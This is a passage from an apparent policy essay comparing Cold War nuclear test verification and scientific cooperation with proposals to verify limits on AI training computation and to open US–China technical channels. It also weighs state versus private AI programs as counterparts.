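Random error remains after calibration. Suppose the visitors object only to readings so high that a run exactly at the limit would produce them one time in 40. The next table shows how often they would miss a run 50 percent over the limit. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty here means, as it did in the 1988 debate, the factor that covers 95 percent of measurements.

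| Uncertainty | Readings for a run exactly at the limit | Chance that a run 50 percent over the limit escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.5 to 2 × 10^23 | 79 percent |
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.77 to 1.3 × 10^23 | 14 percent |
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.91 to 1.1 × 10^23 | Practically none |

Before calibration, American estimates of the yield of Soviet tests were uncertain by a factor of 2, while the official uncertainty for CORRTEX was a factor of 1.3. Nobody knows how accurate a power meter would be on a foreign computing cluster, and a joint experiment would be a good way to find out.

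This would be easier than the 1988 work in two respects. The host can train a throwaway model on public text with public code, so it has no secret design to protect, whereas Los Alamos had to explode a real bomb. The visitors can also check the true answer themselves by rerunning parts of the job. Renting the chips would be cheap. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 500 chips for five days would cost $180,000, slightly less than Los Alamos promised VNIIEF in its first two contracts. Buying the hardware would cost much more. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing these tools would cost tens of millions of dollars, in the same range as the $25 million nuclear test in Nevada.

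A cooperative run would not show whether the method works against a host that cheats. In 1988 both hosts wanted the measurement to succeed. The two sides would therefore need a second round under IFP's rules, in which the host tries to disguise its training. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step. IFP thinks it may be trivial to tell the two apart if the operator isn't hiding anything, but considers it an open question whether this is possible when the operator is. A host could smooth out the peaks or tamper with the meter. IFP also warns that no contest will match the skill of a real intelligence service.

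### Where the comparison with nuclear tests fails

Seismologists in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without anyone's permission. A training run produces no comparable signal, and AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces for an inspector to find afterward. A large data center draws a lot of power and gives off heat, which satellites can detect, but it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are computing. The visitors' meter would also miss anything the host runs on a second, undeclared cluster.

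Most proposals begin by tracking chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 essay on one such plan, compares chips to plutonium and enriched uranium because they are scarce and a dangerous program cannot do without them. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Even so, inspectors would find it hard to decide how often to visit. For uranium, they can calculate how long a country would need to make enough for one bomb. AI Frontiers notes that nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly and specialists do not understand well how these abilities depend on training computation.

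A limit on computation also becomes less restrictive over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, by contrast, allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974. IFP estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10^23 operations could build a year from now what would take 10^24 today, and exceeding the limit by 50 percent would gain only about two months of progress. The American and Soviet negotiators needed twenty months after the second joint explosion to finish their treaty rules. Over twenty months at tenfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 50.

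Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up with better development methods, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller clusters, until the rule covered ordinary companies and universities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that better methods would weaken its own proposal, which would prohibit some research as well as large training runs. Whether a measurement is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 or 1.1 is a minor problem compared with the weakening of the limit as methods improve.

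Models can also be copied, so a country that secretly breaks a limit once can run the resulting model on every suitable chip it owns. Anyone who steals a finished model needs no training run, and IFP says AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing one.

Computation is also only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI system is. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), writing from an Energy Department laboratory with long experience of nuclear monitoring, recall that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show that a military AI system will not start or escalate a war. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computation tracks risk more closely in military systems than in general ones, but present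 this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

Finally, a rule may have to cover what developers do with a model after training it. The employees who signed the July statement were worried about AI systems that do AI research, and a company could expand such work by running more copies of a model it already has. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, but inspectors would have to monitor the use of models continuously and much closer to a company's secrets. Even then, some rules may be impossible to check, such as IFP's example of a rule that allows a certain kind of training only if its purpose is to make models safer.

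Other rules about use look more practical. If a developer may run only one approved model, inspectors can pick a few of the developer's recorded answers at random, give the approved model the same questions in a sealed facility, and check whether the answers match. Weapons scientists could not rerun a nuclear test this way because the explosion destroyed the device.

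## Would state AI programs find such channels easier to open than private firms?

The table compares the nuclear cases and adds two channels that China's weapons scientists kept open after 1999, one with Stanford University and one with the Russian institutes.

| Case | Who owned the participants | Who authorized it | Secrets at stake | Balance of strength | Product | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
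| Seismic monitoring, 1986–88 | Private American group; Soviet state academy | Soviet leaders; Washington allowed it | Yields of Soviet tests | Comparable arsenals | Seismic stations and data | American universities and a federal agency took over |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Both governments | Both national leaders | Bomb designs | Comparable arsenals | Two measured tests, then treaty rules | Finished as planned |
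| American–Russian laboratory work, 1992–2014 | Both governments | Energy Department; Minatom | Weapons physics, plutonium stocks | Equal in knowledge, Russia short of money | Joint experiments, better-protected material | Both governments withdrew permission |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991–2013 | Pentagon and private contractors; Russian ministries and armed forces | Congress; both presidents | Warhead storage sites | Comparable arsenals, Russia short of money | Destroyed missiles and submarines | Russia let the umbrella agreement expire |
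| Warhead measurement, 1992–2009 | Both governments | Ministers, under a 1994 agreement | Warhead designs | Comparable arsenals | Working instruments, no inspections | Governments lost interest |
| American–Chinese laboratory work, 1994–99 | Both governments | Committee of American agencies; Chinese military commission | Warhead designs | United States far ahead | Workshops and one demonstration | Accusations of spying |
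| Stanford meetings, from 2004 | Private university; Chinese state institutes | Chinese authorities | Few | China catching up | Analysis of nuclear terrorism and North Korea | Travel limits and the pandemic disrupted them |
| Russian–Chinese laboratory work, from 1992 | Both governments | Both governments | Weapons physics | Russia ahead | Joint science | Still running |

Governments owned the laboratories on both sides in five of the eight cases, including the longest cooperation in the table and the one that ended most bitterly.

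One comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of ownership is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which worked with state laboratories in both the United States and Russia. According to Hecker, its work with the Americans lasted about five years, while its work with the Russians has lasted more than thirty. Ownership can't explain the difference, because the laboratories were state-owned in both cases. Politics is the obvious candidate, though the Russians also offered weapons-related physics that Washington would not discuss.

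The academy's specialists also dealt with both state and private American partners. After 1999 Beijing cut off the Energy Department's laboratories but let the specialists keep meeting their private partners, who were professors and members of the American National Academies. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that oversees civilian reactors, also kept its Chinese contacts, and one of its commissioners visited in the spring of 2001. Beijing seems to have broken with the institutions at the center of the spying scandal rather than with the American state as a whole.

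### A single counterpart

A national AI project could make promises that no company can. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private production, to reserve computing power for its own project. This could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project, though she says it is disputed whether the law could be used that way in practice. A promise by the project to stop training would then cover nearly all of the country's frontier work, while a company such as OpenAI could promise only to stop its own.

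This matters a great deal for agreements on limits but much less for technical contact, because one developer on each side can test a power meter or compare evaluation methods. Los Alamos signed its first contracts with VNIIEF on its own.

Cooperation between state AI programs requires both countries to have one, and China's leading developers are largely private. Even the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does not speak for Beijing. If the United States nationalized AI, its scientists' counterparts would work at DeepSeek, Zhipu and their competitors, and China would have no equivalent of Arzamas-16.

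If the United States nationalized AI development, Beijing might respond by creating its own state program. Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that rivals would have stronger reasons to build their own AI if the United States ran something like the Manhattan Project than if foreigners could invest in American AI companies. Nationalization could therefore give the US program a Chinese counterpart, but by speeding up the race, which is a poor way to begin cooperation.

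China also treated foreign scientists and foreign officials differently. The academy's director could approve foreign contacts himself unless foreign officials took part. Los Alamos staff were treated as scientists, possibly because a university employed them. Staff of an AI project under direct government control might count as officials, and every visit would then need approval from higher up.

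Relying on a single counterpart also means that one scandal can end all contact. A scandal permanently closed the American laboratories' channel to China. If several AI companies each had Chinese contacts, a scandal at one might not end the others' contacts, although Congress could decide to punish them all.

### Authority to share secrets

A government that owned a frontier model could let foreign scientists test it without asking a company. It could also declassify a fact its negotiators needed and sign an agreement protecting visitors from lawsuits.

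Officials with this authority often refuse to use it. When Harold Agnew visited Lop Nur as a private citizen, his hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, or warhead locks. Agnew took the request to Washington, but according to Hecker, the Energy Department turned it down because it thought the Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew considered this very shortsighted. The United States had shared basic designs with the Soviet Union before the treaty existed. By 1994, Hecker's laboratory suspected that Russia might have helped China with the locks.

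A state program would probably also have more secrets than a private firm. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that companies will need help from intelligence agencies to protect their models against foreign governments. At government sites, he writes, such protection can involve windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, intrusive background checks, and required approval for travel to scientific conferences. Some sites exclude people with close friends or family in a rival country. Such a rule would most affect Chinese-born researchers, who are often the best placed to talk with Chinese laboratories.

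These precautions have a good purpose, since the theft of a model could do far more damage than missing a conference. But they restrict the kind of contact that laboratory cooperation grew out of. Yang Fujia, for example, knew someone at Los Alamos because the two had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen.

Secrecy can also make governments misjudge each other. Belfield says it contributed to the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which encouraged an arms race. He adds that a national project could more easily hide the start of a large training run. A rival that knew this would have reason to discount what the project's scientists told it.

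Releasing a document is often not enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes Jeffrey Ding's finding that, in attempts to share nuclear safety technology, more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Legal authority can start that cooperation, but scientists still have to spend time together, and the agencies have to let them. In the Chinese program, the agencies that controlled the agenda never approved the physics topics that both laboratories wanted. A project building AI with military uses would probably attract at least as many overseers.

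Some of the legal advantages do not require state ownership. The umbrella agreement with Russia protected the private contractors who worked for the Pentagon, and the United States could sign a similar agreement for AI companies.

### Shareholders, courts and Congress

Managers of a state program would have to defend their foreign contacts to Congress rather than to investors or in an antitrust suit, and Congress can be harsher.

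The Cox investigation began with two private companies, Loral Space & Communications and Hughes Electronics, which had used Chinese rockets to launch civilian satellites. The government charged both with breaking the rules on exporting military technology. Hecker reports that Loral settled for $14 million in 2002, Hughes was fined $32 million, and public interest in the missile question faded quickly. The committee later added the weapons laboratories to its inquiry, and they lost their entire program with China, though nobody has shown that secrets leaked through it.

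The comparison is slightly unfair to the state side, because warhead designs are more alarming than satellite technology, and an AI company accused of helping China build a weapon would face worse than a fine. But the companies could settle their violations by paying fines. The laboratories needed a political decision to resume their work, and no administration has been willing to make it for more than twenty-five years.

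Antitrust law is an obstacle for American companies that want to coordinate with each other, but less of an obstacle for one American developer comparing test methods with one Chinese developer. The government could also remove the obstacle without buying anything. In one version of Bostrom's plan, it would agree not to enforce antitrust law against one leading AI company, which could then absorb its competitors.

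### Scientists as stewards

Weapons scientists often felt a duty to keep a dangerous technology under control. Hecker found the Chinese scientists he met in 1994 "much like us", eager to protect their country and to do good science. This similarity helped the two sides understand each other quickly.

AI researchers outside government can also feel this way. Company employees signed the July 2026 appeal for tools to slow AI development, and leading scientists from both countries have signed joint statements on the dangers.

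American and Chinese AI researchers also know each other already. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that a good deal of academic cooperation between the two countries continued, along with some between companies, while the two governments cooperated very little. AI did not come up at a summit between the two presidents until 2023. In 1986, by contrast, most Soviet weapons designers had never met an American one. State control made contact possible for them because the state had been preventing it. AI researchers now meet at conferences and write papers together, so moving them into a state program would more likely close channels than open them.

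### Private visitors came first

Private Americans reached the Soviet and Chinese nuclear test sites before any official US delegation. The NRDC's seismologists were near Semipalatinsk about eighteen months before the government's first inspection team, and Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, toured Lop Nur roughly a decade before serving Los Alamos scientists did. The US government could let private visitors go without making any commitment, and disown them if the visit went badly.

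Being private did not guarantee access, however. In 1966 American scholars set up a committee, based at the National Academy of Sciences, to restart scientific exchanges with China. Hecker writes that it made little progress for years. The Chinese preferred groups such as the Federation of American Scientists, which often criticized American nuclear policy. The exchanges had to wait until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. The first Chinese scientists arrived that November, and about five delegations a year traveled in each direction until 1977.

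Private contacts also achieved less once they were established. Brad Roberts reviewed several unofficial nuclear dialogues with China for Livermore in 2020. He concluded that they had helped each side understand the other's doctrines and vocabulary, but produced no lasting change in policy and did little to reduce mistrust. Hecker briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his visits to North Korea's nuclear sites, but says the briefings had little effect on policy.

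The nuclear record seems to offer a choice between private groups, which could start early, and state laboratories, which could do more. AI companies fit neither description. Governments tolerated contacts by NRDC and Stanford partly because neither had nuclear weapons or warhead designs. OpenAI and Anthropic are also private, but they hold secrets as Los Alamos did, because they own the models a rival would most like to see. Washington is therefore likely to treat their foreign contacts much as it treated the laboratories'.

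### Other explanations for the 1990s

The American–Russian program was by far the largest of the laboratory efforts, and people who cite laboratory cooperation as a model usually mean this program. Four conditions unrelated to ownership may explain its size.

| Condition | Joint experiment, 1988 | Russian program after 1991 | Chinese program, 1994–99 | American and Chinese AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
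| One state was in collapse | No | Yes | No | No |
| One side paid for most of it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both sides had mature technology | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Neither side was building up | No | Yes | No | No |

The Soviet collapse probably explains the speed and size of the Russian program better than its existence. It left a government too weak to object and scientists who needed work, and it gave Washington a reason to hurry. But it cannot explain why anyone wanted to cooperate, because Soviet institute leaders were already inviting Americans to the closed cities in 1990. In China, Hecker expected to find turmoil like Russia's and found none, yet the Chinese scientists were just as keen to cooperate. According to Hecker, the weapons establishments of all three countries reached out to one another within a few years of the Soviet breakup.

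American money mattered for similar reasons. Russian institutes that could not pay salaries had a strong incentive to keep working with Los Alamos, and the program shrank as Russia recovered. In the Chinese program, each side covered its own costs, and the effort stayed very small. Nobody in AI is in the position of the Russian institutes. Leading Chinese developers want advanced chips more than dollars, and Washington is trying to keep those chips from them.

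Mature arsenals made it safer for the United States and Russia to talk. Both had long testing records, so neither was likely to learn much from the other that would change the balance between them. China, with far fewer tests, had more to gain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a related argument about the Nonproliferation Treaty, that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. AI has not reached a similar plateau. A training method that seems minor this year could prove very important next year, so it is hard for either side to know what it can safely discuss.

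The most obvious difference from the US–Russian case is that there is a race in AI. By the mid-1990s, the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals and had stopped testing. China was still modernizing its arsenal and, by Hui Zhang's count, carried out seven tests between 1992 and 1996. Some contact is still possible during a race, however. The United States shared its early warhead locks with the Soviet Union while its own arsenal was growing toward a peak of about 31,000 weapons.

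*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be so damaging that even selfish states should prefer an agreement to control it. If governments come to believe this, they will want a way to verify compliance and will let scientists on both sides work on it. But governments would have the same incentive whether the scientists worked for a ministry or a company.

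On these four conditions, AI today looks more like the Chinese program than the Russian one. The 1988 experiment is a more hopeful comparison, since it also took place while both sides were still testing weapons and paying their own costs. It had a narrow goal, an end date, and two leaders who wanted a result.

### How far so few cases can go

Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. Hecker and Mikhailov appear in several, and each program drew on people who had met in an earlier one. Much of the evidence also comes from participants. Nobody has compiled a list of the channels that scientists wanted to open but never could, so the table leaves out the most complete failures.

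The Chinese program and NRDC are only one case each, but they are enough to show that state ownership on both sides does not guarantee that a channel stays open, and that a private group can get into a rival's most sensitive territory. No laboratory channel in this record survived for long once a government wanted it closed, whatever friendships, shared expertise or unfinished work it involved.

The cases cannot show how much more likely one kind of owner is to succeed, or which of the four conditions mattered most, because all four were present in the Russian program at once. They also include no private organization that owned the dangerous technology. For AI, the missing cases are state programs, since Bostrom knew of no frontier AI effort run by a national government in 2025.

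A state AI program would probably find technical channels harder to open than AI companies would if governments did not intervene. With approval from national leaders, it could probably do more through those channels. But governments probably would intervene with the companies, so the practical difference may be small. The nuclear cases depended mainly on government authorization, and a government can authorize a company as easily as a laboratory.

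### Arrangements between state and private

A government could license a company to work with a foreign partner on specified subjects. Defense contractors already operate under similar controls. Bostrom writes that officials grant security clearances, decide what contractors may tell foreigners, and station government employees in their factories, though the government usually owns no part of the company. An AI license could, for example, let a developer and its foreign partner compare methods for catching dangerous biology requests but forbid any discussion of training.

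Licensing would give scientists legal cover and let them solve the technical problems themselves, but it would not prevent mistakes. Loral and Hughes were subject to the export rules that Bostrom describes, and both paid penalties for violations. The details also need work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how companies could share safety and security research internationally, and what the advantages and disadvantages of sharing each kind would be.

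Government testing institutes could instead exchange information on the companies' behalf. Belfield suggests that an AI project run jointly by allied countries could give a rival redacted versions of its risk assessments and test results, enough to reassure it without helping it catch up. He is describing a single large project, but an institute such as CAISI could do the same for private developers if they agreed. The best precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept its Chinese contacts after 1999. It dealt with civilian reactor safety and held no warhead designs that could leak. A testing institute would have the same protection only while it stayed out of classified work. Because CAISI depends on voluntary access, companies could also end the arrangement at any time.

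A third model is the contractor-run laboratory, where the government owns the property and a private contractor employs the staff. Its main advantage for foreign contact may be that it can keep part of the laboratory open to outsiders. In the 1980s, about a thousand outside scientists used a particle accelerator at Los Alamos each year. The accelerator's director, Louis Rosen, toured China in 1981, and Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how the country could catch up in science. Rosen told him to send hundreds of young scientists abroad for at least a year. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree.

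Sun Zuxun was among the Chinese scientists who came. He later led the specialists who built China's system for tracking nuclear material, and by 1994 he was president of the institute where the two countries would hold their joint demonstration. The open half of Los Alamos had been training China's experts for a decade by July 1994, when Washington authorized the weapons laboratories' program. Hecker also records that five Chinese safeguards specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories by then.

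A state AI program could copy this by keeping a separate campus for unclassified safety research on small models, where foreign scientists could work for months. Security officials would object, with some justification, that visitors would also learn how a good laboratory works. Los Alamos accepted that risk for particle physics, and the case for accepting it is at least as good for research on preventing accidents.

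Of the three arrangements, exchange through testing institutes looks easiest to start, because it requires no new ownership and puts the fewest secrets at risk. Licensed companies could join once the two sides had a subject that needed their engineers. The contractor-run laboratory is mainly useful as a model for a government that has already decided to build its own AI.

### For and against a centralized project

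People who want governments to take over AI development mostly cite security, speed or the ability to pause development. Contact with rivals is usually secondary, and few claim a national project would be good at it.

Belfield ranks three ways for Western countries to develop advanced AI. The table shows the rankings on the four properties most relevant to relations with a rival, where 1 is best.

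| Property | Private companies | National project | American-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids conflict between states | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgments. He prefers the allied project partly because its members would have to tell each other when a large training run was about to start, and could pass some of that information to a rival. It would also be hard to persuade several allies to join a surprise attack in secret. He calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of his five phases.

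The low rank for a national project is convincing, but the high rank for an allied one is less so. Chinese officials would see a coalition of American allies that controlled the supply of advanced chips and shut out countries that rejected its rules. The coalition's internal paperwork might reassure them about a surprise attack, but not about China's long-term position.

Two publications from Forethought, a research group, show that the question is unsettled. In 2024 Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western project because it would concentrate power. It also warned that centralizing could provoke China to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, and could make it politically harder for Washington to pause. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project led by democracies, which would hire one or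 more companies to do the development. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. China could join but would not be a founder, on the assumption that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan would also not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely.

Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get limited access to its AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The offer is generous by the standards of the field, but China would be accepting terms that others had written. In 1988, by contrast, Soviet and American scientists measured each other's bombs on the same terms.

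Bostrom would rather keep development in regulated private companies and let foreigners buy shares, with a possible cap of 20 percent for any one country. A Chinese fund with shares in an American developer would profit from its success and have some say in its decisions, so Beijing might feel slightly less pressure to race. He admits this would not make rivals abandon their own projects. American officials who review foreign investments might also block any large Chinese stake. On arms control, he claims only that his model should be as open to international assurances as a Manhattan Project would be. If he is right about that, wanting to engage with rivals is not a reason to nationalize AI development.

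Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on centralization and asks what a national project would need if one came about. Besides the verification project, she proposes a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, such as the theft of a model or the discovery that further development is too dangerous. A national project would need expertise in both verification and geopolitics, but the nuclear laboratories' experience suggests keeping the two well apart. Three of the five Americans who toured China's weapons sites in 1990 had ties to intelligence. Chinese engineers would have similar reason to worry that visitors from a national AI project were gathering intelligence if the project was also assessing how to stay ahead of them.

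*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is skeptical of proposals to put advanced AI under an international monopoly, which face some of the same obstacles as the failed plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. The people who would attend already work for universities, companies and government institutes, so they could start without any AI program being nationalized.
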